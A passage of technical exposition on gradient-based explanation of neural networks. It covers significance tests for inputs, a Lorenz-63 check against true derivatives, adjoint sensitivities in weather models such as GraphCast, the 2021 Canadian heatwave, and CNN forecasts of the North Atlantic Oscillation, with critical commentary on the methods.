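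The derivative for temperature includes the effect of anything that changes with temperature and isn't an input, such as the hours of daylight. The derivative for the working-day index is less informative. Pizarroso and colleagues found that demand was more sensitive to the index at weekends, but the index is based on the demand expected on each kind of day, relative to a Wednesday, so we would expect demand to rise with it.

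They also checked whether the derivatives depend on how the network was trained. They trained 50 networks, starting from different random weights, for each of three sizes: 1, 10 and 20 hidden neurons. Once the networks were large enough to predict well, the derivatives averaged over the dataset hardly differed from one network to another.

This check used the earlier simulated data, where $Y = X_1^2 - 0.5X_2$ plus noise, rather than the electricity data. The three simulated inputs are independent, so the data vary in every direction, which is the easiest case. If $X_3$ had been a copy of $X_2$, the networks could have split the coefficient of −0.5 between the two inputs in any proportion.

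Horel and colleagues also tested their ranking on independent simulated inputs, and it came out as expected. On the credit card data, they kept only the inputs that made up 90% of the total importance, about 10 of the 23. They trained a network 30 times on these inputs and 30 times on the full set. The average test error was 18.5% with the selected inputs and 18.7% with all 23. They conclude that the other inputs add no significant predictive power.

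The smaller network also had fewer neurons and no regularisation, so the inputs weren't the only difference. The conclusion about prediction still seems reasonable, but defaults may still depend on the dropped inputs. In the thought experiment, dropping $x_1$ would not reduce accuracy even if $x_1$ were the sole cause of $y$.

### Significance tests

A trained network's derivatives for an irrelevant input are almost never exactly zero, so the analyst needs to know how large they could be by chance. White and Racine (2001), in *Statistical Inference, the Bootstrap, and Neural-Network Modeling*, proposed tests for whether an input or group of inputs is irrelevant, using resampling to estimate the effect of chance.

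Resampling is slow for neural networks. Horel and Giesecke (2019), in *Significance Tests for Neural Networks*, avoid it with a test that needs only one trained network. Their null hypothesis for input $j$ is

$$\lambda_j = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial f_0}{\partial x_j}\right)^2\right] = 0$$

where $f_0$ is the true relationship between the inputs and the average value of $y$. The hypothesis is therefore about the world rather than the network. The test statistic is the same average with the trained network in place of $f_0$. Horel and Giesecke work out the distribution that this statistic, suitably rescaled, approaches under the null hypothesis as the data and the number of neurons grow. If the observed value would be very unlikely under that distribution, the test rejects the hypothesis that the input is irrelevant.

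The proof covers networks with one hidden layer and sigmoid activation functions, trained on independent examples. It also assumes that every combination of input values within the range can occur. This assumption excludes the thought experiment, where $\lambda_1$ has no definite value because $x_1$ never changes alone in the data.

The network also approaches $f_0$ slowly as the data grows. With eight inputs, the paper's formula implies that 100 times as much data reduces the error only about threefold, compared with tenfold for ordinary linear regression.

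A significant result doesn't establish that an input causes anything. A barometer reading helps predict storms, so it would be significant in a good test, but moving the needle wouldn't prevent a storm.

### A system with known equations

In most applications nobody knows the true derivatives. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, therefore studied the Lorenz-63 system, a simplified model of convection with three variables:

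$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z$$

Its state circles one of two lobes and switches between them at irregular times. When the state is near the region between the lobes, a tiny change can determine which lobe it circles next.

Their network takes the three variables as input and predicts their values 0.25 time units later. It explained 99.99% of the variance in new data. To get the true derivatives, Higgs and colleagues linearised the equations at each of the 25 time steps in the forecast and followed a small change through all of them. This multiplies 25 Jacobians together, as the chain rule multiplies the Jacobians of a network's layers.

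They then applied the formulas of the explanation methods to these true derivatives. This gave a separate correct answer for each of three questions:

| Question | Methods | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| How would the forecast change if the state changed slightly? | Gradient | True derivative |
| How much does each variable contribute, judging by the slope at this state? | Gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation | True derivative times the variable's value |
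| Why does this forecast differ from the one for the average state? | Integrated gradients, Shapley values | True derivative averaged along the line from the average state, times the distance |

At 500 points, the methods generally did well on their own question and badly on the others. The sizes of their scores correlated with the matching answer at 0.86 to 0.99 and with a mismatched answer at 0.19 to 0.33. The first range excludes one version of relevance propagation that discards negative evidence. The signs agreed with the matching answer 90–100% of the time and with a mismatched one 65–76% of the time.

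The difference is easy to see between the lobes, where $x$ and $y$ are near zero. The gradient is large for $y$ and fairly large for $x$, because small changes matter most in that region. Integrated gradients assigns both variables small values, because the state is close to the method's reference. Shapley values with nearby states as the reference gave a pattern much like the gradient's.

This is encouraging for the use of gradients, since an accurate network learned roughly the right derivatives. But Higgs and colleagues found that the explanations were least faithful in the stable lobes, where the forecasts were best. They argue that errors grow slowly there, so a network can have the wrong sensitivities and still forecast well.

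That argument is sound, but their measure of error, the angle between the computed and true matrices, may exaggerate the pattern. Suppose the true dynamics stretch a small change by 10 in one direction and by 0.1 in another. A network that matches the first and gives zero for the second has a cosine similarity of 0.99995, which is almost perfect. If both directions were stretched by 1, the same mistake would give 0.71. Missing the weaker direction therefore lowers the similarity less where one direction dominates, as it does between the lobes.

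The shape of the data may also contribute. The system's states lie very close to a butterfly-shaped surface, so the training data barely constrain the derivative in the direction perpendicular to that surface.

### Adjoint sensitivity

Weather forecasters used derivatives of this kind, called adjoint sensitivities, long before neural networks made forecasts. An adjoint sensitivity is the derivative of one number in a forecast, such as tomorrow's wind speed over a city, with respect to every value in the starting conditions.

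A toy forecast has two values, the temperature $T$ in a town and the temperature $U$ of the air upwind. At each step, $T$ becomes the average of $T$ and $U$, while $U$ stays the same. To find what the town's temperature after two steps depends on, we work backward through its derivatives with respect to $T$ and $U$. These are 1 and 0 at the end, 0.5 and 0.5 one step earlier, and 0.25 and 0.75 at the start, so the forecast depends mostly on the temperature upwind.

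Computing a forecast's sensitivity to its initial conditions is backpropagation through time steps instead of layers. For a physics-based model, developers have to write and maintain a separate program, the adjoint model, to compute these sensitivities. A neural forecast model doesn't need one because automatic differentiation, which training already uses, computes the same derivatives.

The derivatives of a neural weather model can be checked against the adjoint of a physics-based model, a check that image classifiers lack. In *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for Xynthia, a storm that struck western Europe in 2010, using the kinetic energy over the Bay of Biscay as the output. *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (2025) reports that the two sets of derivatives closely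 resembled each other at a lead time of 36 hours. According to Higgs and colleagues, both showed the same narrow band of moist air as the main influence on the storm, although the network's map was smoother.

This is much stronger evidence than a plausible-looking map, because the physics-based derivatives come from equations and not from the network's training data. But the evidence comes from one storm, and a physics-based model only approximates the atmosphere.

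Other networks have done worse on the same kind of check. Higgs and colleagues describe a 2026 comparison by Tian and co-workers that included GraphCast, a neural weather model from Google DeepMind. GraphCast's derivatives were numerically exact but physically implausible. They stayed too large at the original location, lacked the expected pattern upwind, and were about ten times too large for moisture. The toy forecast would have a similar error if its derivatives were 0.75 for the town and 0.25 for the air upwind.

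The thought experiment suggests one way this can happen. Away from the equator, large-scale wind and pressure stay close to a fixed balance, so past weather contains few cases in which one changed without the other. The equations of a physics-based model specify what would happen in such a case, but a network trained on past weather has few such cases to learn from.

### The 2021 heatwave

In late June 2021, the temperature in western Canada reached 49.6 °C, beating the national record by 4.6 degrees. *Validating Deep Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (2024) cites an analysis of physics-based forecasts started on 17 June, ten days before temperatures began to peak, none of which predicted how hot it would get.

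The forecasts could have failed because the models were wrong or because their starting conditions were. Vonich and Hakim investigated the starting conditions in 2024 with GraphCast. They ran a forecast, measured its error, and used the gradient to adjust the starting conditions while keeping the weights fixed. *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* describes the result as a more accurate reconstruction of the starting conditions than ERA5, a standard record of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. In a 2026 paper that Higgs and colleagues cite, Vonich and Hakim used such corrections to reduce ten-day forecast errors by 86%.

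Adjusting the starting values can improve a forecast while moving them further from the truth. Suppose the atmosphere doubles some quantity over ten days, but the model multiplies it by only 1.8. From the true starting value of 10, the model predicts 18 instead of 20. The gradient method would raise the starting value to about 11.1, from which the model correctly predicts 20.

The adjustment also has a lot of freedom because the starting conditions contain more than ten million values, even though *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) uses a small version of GraphCast with a one-degree grid. The paper computes gradients through forecasts of up to 32 days, which takes up to 128 consecutive runs of the network. Because the grid is coarse, the findings apply only to large weather systems.

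Starting a different model from the adjusted conditions helps to separate the two explanations. If the original conditions were wrong, the second model's forecast should improve too. If the adjustment only makes up for a fault in GraphCast, it probably won't, unless both models have the same fault, as two networks trained on the same weather record might.

The same technique can make a forecast more extreme instead of more accurate. *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* uses it to search for starting conditions that would have made the 2021 heatwave worse in NeuralGCM, a model that combines physical equations with learned components. The resulting heatwave was 3.7 °C hotter than the most extreme of 75 ordinary runs. The extra heat could be a flaw in the model rather than a real possibility, since attacks on image classifiers also follow the gradient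 to an extreme output. The heat did come with stronger high pressure aloft, a familiar feature of heatwaves, which is somewhat reassuring.

### Sea temperatures and the North Atlantic Oscillation

Data are much scarcer in seasonal forecasting. The North Atlantic Oscillation (NAO) is a seesaw in air pressure over the North Atlantic that affects temperature and rainfall across Europe. *CNN-based forecasting of early winter NAO using sea surface temperature* (Provenzano, Gastineau and colleagues, 2026) trains a CNN to predict the NAO in November and December from maps of sea surface temperature one, two and three months earlier. A separate network is trained for each year from 1940 to 2023, with that year left out of the training data.

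The predictions correlated at 0.50 with the observed values, compared with 0.44 for a version of the network without nonlinearities. To find out where the skill came from, Provenzano and colleagues multiplied the absolute gradient by the absolute temperature anomaly at each grid point. They averaged the resulting maps separately over nine well-predicted years with a positive NAO and nine with a negative NAO.

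The equatorial Pacific stood out, along with parts of the North Atlantic. This fits earlier research that links El Niño, a periodic warming of the equatorial Pacific, to a positive North Atlantic Oscillation (NAO) in early winter. The Indian Ocean mattered little, although other recent research gives it a dominant role.

As a check, they compared years with a strong or moderate El Niño, or its cold counterpart La Niña, with the other years. The correlation was 0.57 in the El Niño and La Niña years and 0.46 in the others, which they take as evidence that the Pacific affects the network's skill. But with 22 and 52 years in the groups, the difference is less than one standard error, even if November and December count as independent.

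The maps are also weaker evidence than they look. As with gradient times input on images, multiplying by the anomaly gives higher scores to places where the sea temperature varies a lot, such as the equatorial Pacific. A map of the anomalies alone would show how much of the pattern comes from this. Taking absolute values also discards the sign, so the maps can't show whether a warmer Pacific raises the predicted NAO, as the earlier research would suggest.

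The networks also have very little training data for the 91,800 temperature values that each prediction uses. The 5,124 daily training examples overlap so much that Provenzano and colleagues count them as about 118 independent ones. These can determine the gradient in at most about 118 directions, and the architecture and training method determine the rest. The networks for different years agree partly because any two share almost all their training data.

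Finally, the NAO itself changes the temperature of the North Atlantic. Provenzano and colleagues used earlier sea temperatures to reduce this problem, but smoothing leaves only about ten days between the latest sea data and the predicted NAO. If the NAO stays in the same phase for longer than that, the sea temperature could, like the barometer, help to predict the NAO over the next few weeks without affecting it, because it records the recent NAO.
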